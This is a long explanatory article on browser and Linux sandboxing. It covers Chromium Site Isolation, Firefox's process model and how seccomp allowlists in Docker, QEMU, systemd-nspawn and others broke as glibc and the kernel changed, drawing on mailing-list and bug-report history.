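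Separate processes were not enough, because a page could still request private data from another site, such as a bank statement, as though it were an image. The image would fail to display, but the statement would then be in the attacker's process. Chromium therefore withholds HTML, JSON and most XML responses, which often contain private data, but only after checking that the contents match the labelled type. Many sites label their scripts wrongly, so blocking by label alone would have stopped 20% of responses. With the check, Chromium blocks less than 1%. Reis and colleagues call this a default-allow policy and say that they put compatibility first.

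The work took five years and about 350 contributors, who changed or added about 450,000 lines of code. Chromium had about 1.7 million lines in total in 2008. Nearly every feature that dealt with a whole page needed changes. For instance, searching for a word in a page now involves several processes, and the browser must not leak to one process whether another found a match.

The effect on users was smaller. In data from Chrome users on Windows in October 2018, the median number of renderers rose from 4.4 to 6.2, and total memory use rose by 9–13%. The time before a page first showed content increased by at most 2.25%. The slowdown was greater when users went back or forward to a page, at 28% for the faster end of the range. During the rollout, the team received around 20 reports of bugs in the new code and found no reason to switch it off.

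Reis and colleagues also counted reports of bugs that let one site read another's documents. They found nine in the six months before the launch and two in the six months after, and Site Isolation already contained both of the later bugs on desktop computers. These numbers are small, and researchers may have turned to other targets. The 94 such bugs reported from 2014 to 2018 are stronger evidence, because Site Isolation contains them in principle, within its stated limits. One of those limits is that images and media from other sites still enter the renderer.

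Limited memory has restricted site isolation on phones. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Chrome on Android isolates only sites that users log into. *Q3 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, October 2025) reports another Android experiment with isolating every site. Bawa's team was also testing finer isolation, which would separate addresses within one site, but only on devices with enough memory.

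### Firefox

Firefox reached a similar design later, starting from an older program. Its developer, Mozilla, had to move web content out of the main process, in a project called Electrolysis, before a sandbox could be effective. Mozilla began work on its version of Site Isolation in April 2018 and started releasing it to users in May 2021 (The Hacker News, 2021). Until then, Firefox had spread all web pages over eight content processes, so different sites could share a process.

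Mozilla's *Process Model* describes Firefox's current design, in which an unsandboxed parent process starts and manages all the others. These include processes for web content and helpers for tasks such as graphics, media decoding and network traffic. On Linux, Firefox relies mainly on seccomp because more than 99% of its users there have it. When code in a content process tries to open a file, Firefox intercepts the call and sends the request to a broker outside the sandbox, which checks the path.

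### Where the restrictions are weaker

The renderer has the tightest sandbox. Other processes need more access, and the graphics process is the hardest to confine. It sends work to the graphics card through drivers in the kernel, so its sandbox has to allow access to those drivers. It also loads code from other companies, and web pages can send it complex data directly. Chromium's *Why Graphics?* lists these properties as reasons attackers find the process attractive.

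Chromium's *Unsandboxed Processes by Platform*, last updated for Chrome 128 in 2024, shows how much protection depends on the operating system:

| Process | Windows | macOS | Desktop Linux | Android |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renderer | sandbox | sandbox | sandbox | sandbox |
| Graphics | sandbox | sandbox | none | none |
| Network | none | sandbox | none | none |
| Browser (the broker) | none | none | none | none |

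On Windows, the graphics process has looser restrictions than a renderer. On Android, it runs with no sandbox, because the operating system sets the sandbox's rules and Chrome cannot loosen them for a process that needs slightly more access. It also runs under the same user identity as the browser process, and Chromium's *Chrome Android Sandbox Design* states that nothing separates the privileges of the two. An attacker who takes over the graphics process on Android therefore gains the browser's rights without crossing another boundary.

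Google's developers are trying to reduce what the graphics process does. Bawa reported in 2025 that they were preparing to move ANGLE, the code that handles 3D graphics commands from web pages, into the renderer's sandbox. An attacker who exploited a bug in ANGLE would then gain much less.

The network process has proved difficult to sandbox too. By May 2024, Google was telling business customers that Chrome would soon sandbox it on Windows. In December 2025, *Revert "Enable network sandbox by default on Windows"* (Harris, 2025) undid a change that had turned the sandbox on by default, citing only a bug number. The following April, *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reported that the team was still experimenting with the sandbox.

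### Redesigning a program and wrapping it

A renderer receives its page and images through messages, so its sandbox can refuse nearly all direct access to files. Janus had to let ghostscript open files because ghostscript was written to open them itself, and someone then had to specify which ones. Because the renderer needs so little direct access, its allowlist of system calls can be short. The list can also stay fairly stable, since most new web features require a new kind of message rather than a new system call from the renderer.

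This approach requires control of the source code. In 2008, Chromium ran plug-ins such as Flash Player outside the sandbox, with all the user's rights, because their makers had written them to use the camera and save files. Graphics drivers pose a similar problem now. On Windows, some code inside the sandbox still expects to open files directly. Chromium's developers could not change that code, so the browser wraps it, intercepting certain calls and forwarding them to the broker. Chromium's diagnostics show such rules for the system's font folder.

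The broker requires the most continuing work. It acts with the user's rights on messages from processes that may be hostile, so every message it accepts adds to the attack surface. For example, to let web pages use USB devices, the browser process must decide which page may use which device. In August 2026, ALT Linux's *ALT-PU-2026-14155-1* (2026) listed a faulty permission check in that feature. The flaw might have let an attacker who controlled a renderer and could also deceive the user run code outside the sandbox. Site Isolation has needed similar repairs. In PortSwigger's *Confining untrustworthy code*, Oskov said his team had fixed ways to bypass it in payments, WebSockets (which keep a connection to a server open) and several other features.

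Such errors can survive for a long time. In early 2026, Google used its Gemini model to search Chrome's code and found a flaw in the broker that would have let a compromised renderer read local files. The flaw had been there for more than 13 years, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026). That is most of Chrome's history, and protecting local files was one of the sandbox's three original aims.

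Google is now using Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, to rewrite the part of the broker that checks what each renderer may do (Bawa, 2026, *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security*). By April 2026, the new version was running in Chrome's earliest test release, and the team had eliminated almost all cases in which a check failed because the browser process lacked the information it needed. Programmers still have to write correct access rules for each new feature, such as which page may use a USB device, because Rust does not supply those rules.

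## Why do allowlists break when nobody attacks them?

An allowlist can break when the software beneath a program changes, even if nobody has changed the program or its filter. On Linux, separate groups develop the kernel, the C library and the other libraries, and a change to any of these can alter which system calls the program makes.

### glibc 2.26 and `openat`

Programs mostly reach the kernel through the C library, which is glibc on most Linux systems. When a program calls the function `open`, glibc determines which system call opens the file. For years it used the system call of the same name. In late 2016, glibc developer Adhemerval Zanella wrote a change that made the function use `openat` instead, which reached users in version 2.26 the following summer.

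For a program with an allowlist, the failure went like this:

1. A programmer writes code that opens files with glibc's `open` function.
2. She checks which system call this produces, finds `open`, and adds it to the allowlist.
3. The program works, and she moves on to other things.
4. A user's system updates glibc to version 2.26. The program's source code and its filter stay the same.
5. The program calls the function `open`, and glibc now makes the system call `openat`.
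6. The filter has no entry for `openat` and refuses it, so the program can no longer open files.

Kerrisk (2017), in *Seccomp implications for glibc wrapper function changes*, reported that one of his own demonstration programs had stopped working in this way. KDE's screen locker had a similar problem, which caused a test to fail under glibc 2.26. Fabian Vogt, who fixed it, said the filter did not handle `openat` correctly.

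### Who was at fault?

Kerrisk asked glibc's developers not to make such changes "lightly or gratuitously", and noted that Zanella's change came with no explanation. arnd (2017) gave one in *The inherent fragility of seccomp()*, a discussion under an article on the Linux news site LWN. Newer processor architectures offer `openat` but not `open`, and every kernel that glibc still supported had `openat`, so using it everywhere removed a difference between machines.

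Florian Weimer (2017), a glibc developer at Red Hat, disagreed with Kerrisk in the same thread. He wanted such changes "as often as possible", to remind people that system-call filters do not suit a system whose parts, unlike OpenBSD's, come from separate projects. He also warned that a filter can make a program fall back on older calls with known faults, such as a source of random numbers that may supply them before the kernel is ready. Kerrisk accepted this as a good summary of the other side and added a list of caveats to the seccomp manual page.

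Some LWN readers blamed the people who write filters. sasha (2017), in *openat() was available before*, argued that anyone who dealt with `open` and forgot `openat` had written a bad filter from the start. Another reader replied that sasha had the effect backwards, because the filter was an allowlist and the omission had made the program unusable but not vulnerable. Jonathan Corbet, LWN's editor, didn't think anyone was blaming glibc, and said that "fragility" in the article's title referred to seccomp.

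It is partly fair to call this careless, since Linux had offered `openat` since 2006 and an author in 2017 could have listed both calls. But even a careful author cannot list a call that does not exist yet.

### Reviewing new calls

juliank, who had just written a filter for the part of Debian's installer APT that downloads packages, thought the problem was manageable. He had gone through all the Linux system calls and put similar ones together, so that permission to open files covered `open` and `openat` alike. For future calls he proposed an automatic check that would regularly look for additions to the kernel and prompt someone to sort them.

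A reader called nix objected that programs load libraries, which load further libraries, and that users add plug-ins the programmer has never heard of, such as speech software for blind people. APT had already had this problem. The packaging tool fakeroot needed calls that APT's list left out, so juliank had widened the list for anyone running APT under fakeroot, a fix he called ugly.

nix also inspected the filters on his own computer. Older versions of glibc had remembered a process's number after the first request, but since version 2.25 the library had made the system call `getpid` each time. Almost a year after that release, several filters still did not permit `getpid`. One belonged to `ntpd`, which sets the computer's clock over the network, and which calls `getpid` in the same source file that defines its filter. nix supposed that these programs were working by luck, and concluded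 that only the simplest programs could keep such a list correct.

The two were partly talking about different jobs. As a third reader pointed out, juliank wanted to review the calls added to the kernel, which is a short list, while nix meant all the calls that a program and its libraries might make. Reviewing new calls deals with new ways of opening a file, but it would not have caught the `getpid` problem, because `getpid` is one of the oldest calls in Unix.

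### `clone3` and glibc 2.34

In 2021 a new call caused much wider breakage. Linux programs had long used `clone` to start processes and threads. Bits called flags in one of its arguments determine whether the kernel creates a process or a thread. A filter can check these flags, so a sandbox can let a program start threads but not processes.

Linux 5.3 added a successor to `clone`, `clone3`, which receives its flags through a pointer. Seccomp filters cannot follow pointers, so a filter must allow every use of `clone3` or none. According to the change notes for Chromium's *Linux sandbox*, Chromium cannot support `clone3` because the sandbox must check the flags to keep sandboxed processes from starting others. Berrangé came to the same conclusion for QEMU in *seccomp*.

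Glibc 2.34, released in August 2021, tried `clone3` first whenever a program wanted a new thread. In outline, its code did this:

```
result = clone3(...)
if result is the error "no such system call":
    result = clone(...)
return result
```

The second line exists for old kernels, which have no `clone3` and return the error code ENOSYS. Glibc then uses `clone` instead, and the program runs normally. But many filters returned EPERM ("operation not permitted") for unlisted calls. Glibc did not try `clone` after that error, so the program could not start a thread.

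Glibc's developers had a reason not to make the library try another method after EPERM. The kernel returns that code when a user lacks the rights for an action, so trying another method would mean ignoring a real denial. The problem is clearest with `faccessat2`, a call that checks whether the user may access a file. If a filter returns EPERM, glibc cannot distinguish a file the user may not access from a block on the call itself. Vorel (2021), in *Linux*, reported that containers with glibc 2.33 had failed because of that call in February 2021, and included a workaround he admitted was very ugly.

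The `clone3` system call caused containers to fail again. Test jobs on GitHub that ran in Fedora containers stopped working, and dimstar began an openSUSE bug report, *docker blocks clone3 syscall*, by writing that "docker again fights against glibc". In *glibc with clone3 in the CentOS 9 buildroot*, markus (2021) found that the problem affected both Docker and its rival Podman on CentOS 7.

Desktop programs crashed too. Many, including the code editor Visual Studio Code and the chat program Element, use Electron, a framework built on Chromium. At that time, Chromium's filter crashed a process that made an unknown call. Launchpad's *Electron applications all crash upon launch* (2021), a bug report from a user of the coming Ubuntu release, noted that Visual Studio Code ran normally with its sandbox turned off. Element offered no such option and would not start.

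### The choice of error code

In a message that Yamaban (2021) quoted with approval on an openSUSE mailing list, Thorsten Kukuk blamed sandbox developers for considering only the system calls in use today and rejecting all others with a permission error. If sandboxes returned ENOSYS for unknown calls instead, programs would behave as they do on a slightly older kernel. Otherwise, he predicted, the same problem would recur with every new call. He added that some projects had left finished fixes unreleased for about six months.

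The developers of runc, the program that starts Docker's containers, had tried to return whichever error code suited the refused call. The kernel's developers number new calls roughly in order, so runc compared the refused call's number with the highest number in the filter. If the call's number was higher, the filter's author had probably written the list before the call existed, so runc returned ENOSYS. If it was lower, runc treated the omission as deliberate and returned EPERM.

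Szabolcs Nagy called runc's rule broken because the result for one call would depend on which unrelated newer calls somebody had allowed. He was writing in the discussion that Weimer (2021) had opened, in *RFC*, on whether to remove `clone3` from the coming glibc release. `clone3` had failed in this way under Docker, and Gravi and Berrangé, in *seccomp*, traced the failure to the rule, which had returned EPERM. A commenter on Launchpad worked out that this happened if Docker's list named a higher-numbered call that runc's filter library recognised, so even an update to that library could change the result for calls nobody had mentioned. Sarai conceded that he would have chosen ENOSYS if he had been starting afresh. But existing filters relied on EPERM, and his team had written the rule when people were "screaming about glibc being broken in containers".

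Kernel and glibc developers were reluctant to adapt to allowlists. When Weimer proposed documenting a workaround for kernel developers in 2020, Hellwig (2020), in *syscalls*, rejected the idea, saying that the trouble came from people who had chosen to return "nonsensical error codes". Glibc's developers kept `clone3` in version 2.34 because Docker had a fix in time, according to a note in a patch from Gentoo. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, removed the call from its own copy of glibc.

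Like any error code, ENOSYS can go unnoticed, especially with functions such as `getpid` that have no way to report failure. A crash also leads a developer to the missing entry faster than odd behaviour does. For that reason, juliank suggested allowing the calls the program needs, stopping the program at any other call the allowlist's author knows about, and returning ENOSYS for calls newer than the list. The filter then stops the program only at calls the author decided to block.

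A fallback also works only while the older call exists. Berrangé noted that QEMU's approach would need revisiting if Linux ever ran on an architecture that offered `clone3` without `clone`, as had already happened with `openat` and `open`. Even when the fallback works, the confined program goes without the new feature. Sarai (2024), in *seccomp filtering for struct pointers*, proposed letting filters check arguments in memory, partly because common filters kept system tools from using the safeguards that `openat2` provides for opening files.

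### When only the kernel changes

A kernel update can break a program even when the program and its libraries stay the same. According to *seccomp* (Cook, 2025), a C library may already contain code for a new system call and start using it as soon as the updated kernel offers it, and Docker's filter then kills the program.

Cook was answering a complaint from Eyal Birger, who reported in January 2025 that programs in Docker containers crashed when somebody attached a certain kind of probe from outside. Administrators can attach these probes to a running program to record when a function returns. To make the probes faster, the kernel's developers had introduced a system call named `uretprobe`, which the kernel inserts into the traced program. The program's author could not have foreseen the call, and the program had no code to handle its refusal.

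Birger (2025), in *seccomp*, argued that it was impractical to make every filter list `uretprobe`, a call that no program makes on its own, and proposed that seccomp let it through unchecked. Cook refused at first. He wrote that seccomp exists to leave policy to others, that a process might want to block `uretprobe`, and that Docker's developers could correct a text file without rebuilding anything. His objection did not prevail, and Ubuntu's kernel team posted the exemption for its own kernel on 18 February.

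mb (2025), in *Protocol ossification*, a discussion of the case on LWN, drew a useful line. People expect to revise a filter when they update the program it confines, but a kernel update comes at another time and from somebody else. A second reader expected less trouble in browsers, whose developers ship the filter and most of the code together. A reader with the name fw disagreed from experience. Containers that return ENOSYS had proved more reliable, he wrote, because most software already supports older kernels. Browsers use many system libraries whose calls keep changing, and users seldom see the breakage because test versions of Linux distributions catch it first. The distributions then take back the offending change until the browsers are ready. If he is right, the record of public bug reports makes browser filters look more stable than they are.

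### Emacs gives up chasing, Lix sets up a review

The developers of Emacs, a text editor, argued in January 2022 over a late change that made its optional system-call filter work with newer versions of glibc. Eli Zaretskii thought the change pointless in the long run: "We cannot chase glibc development forever". Lars Ingebrigtsen defended it because the fault was known and crashes are unpleasant. Stephani (2022), in *emacs-28 6d3608be88*, added that only sandboxed Emacs had broken, and that a sandbox is secure only if it ends any process that makes an unknown call. Zaretskii (2022), in *emacs-28 6d3608be88*, replied that this was his complaint, because sandboxed Emacs stopped working too often to be a reliable option.

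Stephani's requirement was stricter than necessary. A filter that returns ENOSYS blocks the call just as effectively as one that ends the process, and the program may keep running. Still, Zaretskii's point holds for any volunteer project that ships a filter, since changes to glibc determine when the filter needs repair.

The developers of Lix, a tool that builds and installs software packages, decided the work was worth doing. Their filter stops a build from creating two kinds of file: programs that run with their owner's rights, and files with extended attributes, which can carry extra permissions. It used to be a denylist. Then Linux gained `fchmodat2`, a new way to set a file's permissions, and the denylist had no entry for it. The notes to Lix's *libstore/build* describe the replacement, an allowlist with this procedure for upkeep:

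1. A script compares Lix's list with the table of system calls in libseccomp, a widely used library for writing filters, and prints the differences.
2. A developer examines each new call and asks whether it could create either kind of forbidden file.
3. The developer adds the call to the list, or enters it as skipped with a short reason such as "dangerous".
4. Until someone has done this, the filter returns ENOSYS for the call.

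According to the notes, failing to update the list will do little harm. A very recent program would fail as it would on an older kernel, and no dangerous call would be allowed. But the list is long. The core of the change replaces 28 lines of code with 520, and at least five calls are already marked as waiting for a newer glibc. The review is manageable because its scope is narrow. Lix's developers were not trying to find the fewest calls that a build needs, so they permit `reboot` and `mount`, for example. A project with that aim would also have to investigate each program.

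### Ubuntu's limit on user namespaces

Sandboxes can also break when another security measure removes a feature they depend on. Chromium's sandbox on Linux starts with a user namespace, which gives an ordinary process administrator rights inside a confined area and none outside it. These rights let the process cut itself off from the user's files. They also let it reach parts of the kernel that ordinary programs cannot, and attackers have repeatedly used that access to exploit kernel bugs.

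Ubuntu 23.10 introduced a restriction on user namespaces, and Ubuntu 24.04 turned it on by default. Only programs with a profile in AppArmor, one of Linux's security modules, can use user namespaces fully. The profiles are in effect an allowlist of programs, with each entry specifying a file path. Launchpad's *Unprivileged user namespace restrictions break various applications* (2023) records how Ubuntu's developers drew up the list. They searched the distribution's whole archive for software that creates user namespaces, checked each result, and found nearly thirty packages that needed or might need a profile.

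They refused a profile to bubblewrap, a small tool that other programs use to build sandboxes. Any malicious program could start itself through bubblewrap and gain the exemption, so a profile would have undone the restriction. Without a profile, software that relied on bubblewrap broke. In June, OMG! Ubuntu (2024) reported that the browser GNOME Web could no longer create web apps for this reason, and that an update with profiles for scores of programs was coming. The test plan in Launchpad's *fixes for apparmor on noble* did include a bubblewrap profile, but warned that more applications might still be affected.

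The archive search could not cover software from outside the archive. A profile covers Google Chrome in its usual location, but not a developer's own build of Chromium. According to Chromium's instructions, these developers can turn off Ubuntu's restriction, exempt a folder, or use an older sandbox that may be slightly weaker. Developers without administrator rights must run the browser with no sandbox, and should never visit the open web with it. For programs that users can unpack anywhere, a reply to Ubuntu's *AppArmor user namespace creation restrictions cause many applications to crash with SIGTRAP* recommends turning the restriction off.

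Ubuntu's own software has needed the same treatment. In September 2025, several parts of its desktop failed in the version that runs from a USB stick because they could not create their sandboxes. Launchpad's *Cannot unshare userns in livecd* (2025) describes the fix, which was to disable the restriction in that version. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* (2025) says that LXD, a container manager, turns the restriction off completely while LXD runs. The document is also a response to the security company Qualys, which had found three ways around the restriction. One comes from the exemptions themselves, because a program with a broad profile that can run other commands passes its permission on to them. Ubuntu's team called the restriction a trade-off between security and usability and planned to tighten it.

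The conflict now affects AI agents too. Cursor, a coding tool with a built-in agent, runs the agent's commands in its own sandbox. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, that sandbox did not work correctly because its AppArmor profile was incomplete. A reply on Cursor's forum gave no date for a repair and suggested turning off Ubuntu's restriction for the whole machine as a quick fix. Cursor's *AppImage run fails without --no-sandbox on Linux* reports that the portable form of an August 2026 version still crashed at startup because it had no usable sandbox.

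### What can be counted

Linux gained an average of at least nine system calls a year between version 5.1, released in May 2019, and version 5.14, released in August 2021. That rate is a fair guide to the workload of a project like Lix, which reviews new calls one at a time. It is a less reliable guide to how often filters break, because glibc can also start using an old call, as with `openat`, which was eleven years old when it caused trouble.

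Repair times vary more:

| Change | First report | Repair | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| glibc 2.34 uses `clone3`; Docker containers fail | July 2021 | Docker 20.10.10, October 2021 | about 3 months |
| Linux adds `uretprobe`; traced programs in Docker crash | 10 January 2025 | Exemption posted for Ubuntu's kernel, 18 February 2025 | 39 days |
| Ubuntu restricts user namespaces; programs without a profile fail | September 2023 | Still incomplete in August 2026 | almost 3 years so far |

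These are the dates when fixes were published, and users often waited longer to get them. Ubuntu kept `clone3` out of its glibc for one release to stop the Electron crashes. By March 2022, when complaints remained about only one application, Hudson-Doyle (2022), in *Electron applications all crash upon launch*, expected to restore it. That September, a minor glibc update broke Electron programs on Arch Linux. The maintainers closed the bug report, *Upgrade 2.36-3 -> 2.36-4 breaks Electron applications* (2022), without action because Electron's developers had fixed the fault long before and the affected programs had not adopted the fix. In October 2025, four years after glibc 2.34, Miller (2025), in *Bad system call*, was still looking for a way to handle `clone3` in NTPsec, a program that sets clocks and does not use the call itself.

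No one seems to have measured how much work these breakages cause. At least ten projects had to diagnose `clone3` failures, patch them or argue about them, and none published the hours spent. There is also no established figure for how many times a year maintainers must change a typical filter. Someone could count the edits in a project's history, but a single added line may have taken five minutes or weeks of searching. One LWN reader mentioned a ChromeOS filter that blocked remote logins over one type of network address for a few months before anyone noticed.

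## How far were allowlists loosened to keep software working?

When an allowlist breaks a program, the quickest fix is to add the missing call, though allowing more calls in advance is the surest way to avoid further fixes. Both produce excess permission, which is anything the list allows that the confined program does not need. Docker's default filter is a well-documented example. It applies to every container unless the user supplies another, so it has to allow the calls needed by databases, web servers and programs that Docker's developers have never seen.

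Docker's documentation calls its default seccomp profile "moderately protective while providing wide application compatibility" and says it blocks around 44 of more than 300 system calls. The profile is an allowlist, since it returns an error for any call it doesn't list, but it permits roughly 85% of Linux's system calls.

### What containers actually use

Wan, Lo and colleagues (2017), in *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers*, measured how many of the permitted system calls eight popular containers needed. They traced each container's calls while a test suite exercised its functions, and copied the log at regular intervals. New calls stopped appearing in less than two minutes. A script then turned the recorded calls into a filter that refused all others.

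The resulting lists held between 66 and 105 calls. By this measure, the containers used less than 34% of the calls that Docker's profile allowed. Wan and colleagues then ran the core functions of each container under its new filter, and the filters blocked nothing the containers needed. The slowdown was at most 2.14%, slightly less than under Docker's profile.

The simplest case was a container that prints a greeting and stops. It made 24 different system calls, but the greeting program itself made only two, `write` and `exit`. Docker's start-up code made the other 22 after the filter was in place, because Docker has to install the filter while it still has the privileges to do so. Even the shortest allowlist that lets this container run would therefore include 22 calls the program never uses.

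The 34% figure probably overstates the excess in one way and understates it in another. A list recorded from test runs, like any recorded list, misses calls made only by rarely used code, so some of the calls that looked unnecessary would have been needed eventually. But Wan and colleagues counted whole system calls and put no conditions on their arguments. A web server needs `socket` to accept internet connections, but the `socket` entry on their list also permits every other kind of socket that Linux supports, and the 34% doesn't include that excess.

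Docker's documentation still gives the figure of 44 blocked calls, although its table of significant blocked calls now has 55 rows. The table is incomplete, and some rows describe calls that Docker blocks only with certain arguments. Linux already restricts the calls in well over half of the rows to processes with particular capabilities, which are separate rights that together make up an administrator's power. Docker withholds most of these capabilities from containers, so the filter itself adds less protection than the number of blocked calls suggests.

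Docker has also tightened the list. It blocks the three system calls of `io_uring`, a fast interface for input and output, because attackers could use flaws in it to break out of containers.

### QEMU's growing allowlist

QEMU's developers had to confine only their own program but still ended up with a permissive list. QEMU emulates a computer, called the guest, and a hostile guest may be able to take over the QEMU process through a bug in an emulated device. Otubo (2012), in *Sandboxing Qemu guests with Libseccomp*, proposed a system-call filter to limit the damage. He ordered the allowlist by how often each call appeared in a sample recording of a regular guest, so that the filter would check for common calls first. He called the list "a little raw" and asked for help with testing.

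Users had to enable the filter with the option `-sandbox on`. The code contained a note to turn it on by default in version 1.3.

In August 2013, Otubo proposed a second, stricter filter in *adding a second whitelist*. It would take effect once the guest was running, when QEMU needs fewer calls, and would also refuse `select` and the calls that start other programs. His colleague Stefan Hajnoczi pointed out that some users have QEMU run a script when it shuts down, which the new filter would block. Another colleague, Paolo Bonzini, thought it risky to remove `select`, because a library outside QEMU's control might use it.

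Hajnoczi then tried starting QEMU normally on Fedora 19. A window opened but the guest never appeared, because the filter had killed QEMU for requesting shared memory. He guessed that the list suited only the way of running QEMU that Otubo was testing.

Corey Bryant suggested keeping the generous list for `-sandbox on` and offering the stricter rules as a separate option. But he wondered how the developers could add to those rules in a later release without breaking QEMU for people who had chosen them. He also asked whether anyone regularly tested QEMU with the sandbox on. Otubo did, but Bryant wanted tests that didn't depend on him. Four years later, QEMU still had neither a second list nor a strict option.

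The main list kept growing in the meantime, from 197 calls in August 2013 to 220 in September 2017. The later version retained all the earlier calls and added 23, including the shared-memory calls that had stopped Hajnoczi's guest.

### Why QEMU's developers gave up on it

In *How to make seccomp reliable and useful?* (February 2017), Berrangé called QEMU's allowlist a failed approach. He had compared it with the full set of Linux system calls for a couple of minutes and found two more that were missing. One of the missing calls stopped QEMU from running the helper program that connects a guest to the network.

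He didn't think more care would solve the problem. QEMU on his computer used 183 shared libraries, and nobody could work out which parts of them QEMU would run or which system calls those parts would make. A call missing from the allowlist might crash QEMU at startup, when the user would notice and could report it, or after the guest had been running for months, destroying the user's data. The developers had therefore never seriously considered turning the filter on by default.

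The filter offered little in return for that risk. It was meant to let every feature of QEMU work, so it permitted nearly everything QEMU might do, including starting other programs. Berrangé reported that many people had questioned whether it was more than "security theatre", and he tended to agree. He had first intended to send a patch that removed the filter.

Otubo accepted most of the criticism. He wrote that he had become the filter's maintainer because the people approving changes were too busy, and had since done little except approve new calls and pass them on. Some were for new features, and others had been missing from the start.

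### A short denylist with optional groups

Berrangé proposed to deny a few calls that QEMU should never make, allow everything else, and let users opt in to stricter rules. Otubo's first patch is dated less than two weeks later, according to QEMU's commit record, and the project merged it on 15 September 2017. Otubo's *changing from whitelist to blacklist* replaced the list of 220 permitted calls with a list of 22 forbidden ones. It also deleted the old note about making the filter the default in version 1.3.

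The 22 entries block very little. Seven are calls that affect the whole machine, for example by restarting it, attaching a file system or loading a new kernel. The other 15 are names that Linux reserves but doesn't implement, so a program gains nothing by calling them.

Most of the protection comes from four groups, which Otubo's first version of the patches had introduced in March 2017:

| Group | What it covers | Setting when the user turns the sandbox on |
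|---|---|---|
| `obsolete` | Old calls that newer ones have replaced | Denied |
| `elevateprivileges` | Calls that change the user or group a process runs as | Allowed |
| `spawn` | Calls that start other programs | Allowed |
| `resourcecontrol` | Calls that change scheduling and processor use | Allowed |

The groups describe purposes, much like the keywords in OpenBSD's `pledge`. Berrangé wanted libvirt, a program that starts and manages QEMU guests, to choose among the groups without knowing anything about QEMU's code. Three days after the merge, he asked for this in Red Hat's bug tracker, explaining that libvirt doesn't use QEMU's helper programs and could therefore safely forbid QEMU to start any (Berrangé, 2017, *Enable seccomp by out of the box with QEMU >= 2.11*).

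Tomko's first draft, in *qemu*, denied two of the four optional groups, `elevateprivileges` and `spawn`. Berrangé suggested denying `resourcecontrol` too, because libvirt sets scheduling itself before the guest starts. In April 2018, libvirt's developers merged a version that denied all four by default. Red Hat delivered it to customers that October, more than six years after Otubo's original proposal.

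Whether this loosened the filter depends on the user. Anyone already running QEMU with `-sandbox on` got a much weaker filter after upgrading, because the same option now refused only obsolete calls and a few that affect the whole machine. Otubo had written a warning telling these users that the approach had changed and that they should look at the new options. Berrangé asked him to remove it because it would clutter everyone's logs, and said it belonged in the release notes. The merged version prints no warning.

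Users of libvirt, by contrast, had been running QEMU with no filter and now had one. The new filter also blocked `execve`, the call that starts another program, which the old allowlist had permitted. The old filter was stricter by number of calls permitted, but the new one blocked a call that an attacker is more likely to want.

The first version of the denylist's `spawn` group listed `fork`, `vfork` and `execve` but omitted `clone`, which can also create processes.

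### systemd-nspawn moved the other way

Around the same time, the developers of systemd-nspawn replaced its denylist with an allowlist. The tool runs a complete Linux installation in a container and is part of systemd, which manages services on most Linux systems. Poettering had just given users an option to add calls to the denylist or remove them, and he remarked in *nspawn* that the developers might want to switch to an allowlist later, but not yet.

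A few days later, Poettering made the second change, writing that he wanted to "lock things down a bit" and bring the tool closer to Docker. The new list was much stricter than the old one and blocked, for example, an interface for watching file activity. No released version contained the new option yet, so he could change its meaning without breaking anyone's configuration.

A container that holds a whole operating system can run almost any program. If unpredictable software were enough to make an allowlist fail, the container's allowlist should have failed sooner than QEMU's.

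The allowlist probably survived partly because its developers did not look for the fewest calls a container needs. A comment in CentOS's copy of the source code lists the calls the allowlist leaves out, including those for managing encryption keys and swap space, monitoring performance and loading a new kernel. The developers could review that short list of exceptions, whereas QEMU's developers had to work out what 183 libraries might do. The filter also permits some calls only if the container keeps the matching right, called a capability.

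Mistakes in the allowlists also had different consequences. QEMU's filter killed the process, and the guest lost its unsaved data. According to a later patch in CentOS's archive, nspawn's filter returns an error instead, with the code for "no such system call" if it doesn't recognize the call, so that programs can fall back on older calls.

The two projects also differed in how many people encountered mistakes. QEMU's filter was off unless a user asked for it, so relatively few users would have found missing calls, and each gap could remain for years. nspawn's users could not turn its filter off. When Mohan R (2020) asked for a way to do so in *How to disable seccomp in systemd-nspawn?*, Poettering confirmed that there was none but said users could add individual calls. Mohan R replied that adding `openat2` did not work. The next day, Poettering (2020) explained on the same mailing list that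 the new call might require a newer version of libseccomp, the library that translates call names into numbers. Until libseccomp supported `openat2`, a user in that position could not add the call or turn off the filter.

An allowlist this broad differs from a denylist mainly in how it treats new system calls. Although their lists are long, nspawn and Docker kept the part of default deny that refuses new calls until someone has reviewed them.

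### Filters that most users never turn on

Docker also documents an option, `seccomp=unconfined`, that starts a container with no system-call filter. If the filter breaks a program, an administrator can find the blocked call and write a custom profile that allows it, or can skip that work by using this option.

Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running containers across many machines, starts containers without a system-call filter unless someone asks for one, even where the underlying software supplies a profile. In August 2021, version 1.22 added an experimental setting that applies the standard profile to every container on a machine. The setting became stable in version 1.27, in April 2023, but administrators still have to turn it on. Kubernetes' documentation warns that some programs may fail under the profile and need a less restrictive one.

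The risk of breaking software during upgrades explains much of this caution. A cluster may run thousands of containers that have never had a filter, and nobody knows which of them make calls that the profile blocks. If an upgrade turned the filter on by default, all of those calls would start failing at once on users' systems. An opt-in setting lets administrators test first, but the filter stays off wherever they never enable it.

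Java's Security Manager declined over a longer period and eventually disappeared. It came with the first version of Java in the 1990s, mainly to stop applets, small programs embedded in web pages, from reading the user's files. Later versions let administrators grant particular pieces of code permissions, such as reading one folder, and refused everything else.

In 2021, Java's maintainers marked the Security Manager for removal and explained why in a proposal called JEP 411. Browsers no longer ran applets, and few people had ever used the Security Manager to protect servers, but the maintainers had to consider it in every new feature of Java's standard library. They also called its permission model brittle. It had no way to deny a few permissions and allow the rest, so a developer who wanted to restrict only an application's access to files had to identify and grant every other permission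 it needed.

This resembled Berrangé's complaint about QEMU, and Java had no equivalent of his optional groups. A second proposal, JEP 486, permanently disabled the Security Manager in Java 24, released in March 2025. The maintainers advised anyone who still needed a sandbox to use one outside Java, such as a container.

Java's case is weaker evidence about allowlists than QEMU's, because applets would have disappeared under any permission model. It does show how low use and high upkeep reinforce each other. Few developers wrote policies, partly because policies were hard to write, and with so few users, the maintainers' work was difficult to justify.

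### Docker tightens its profile in 2026

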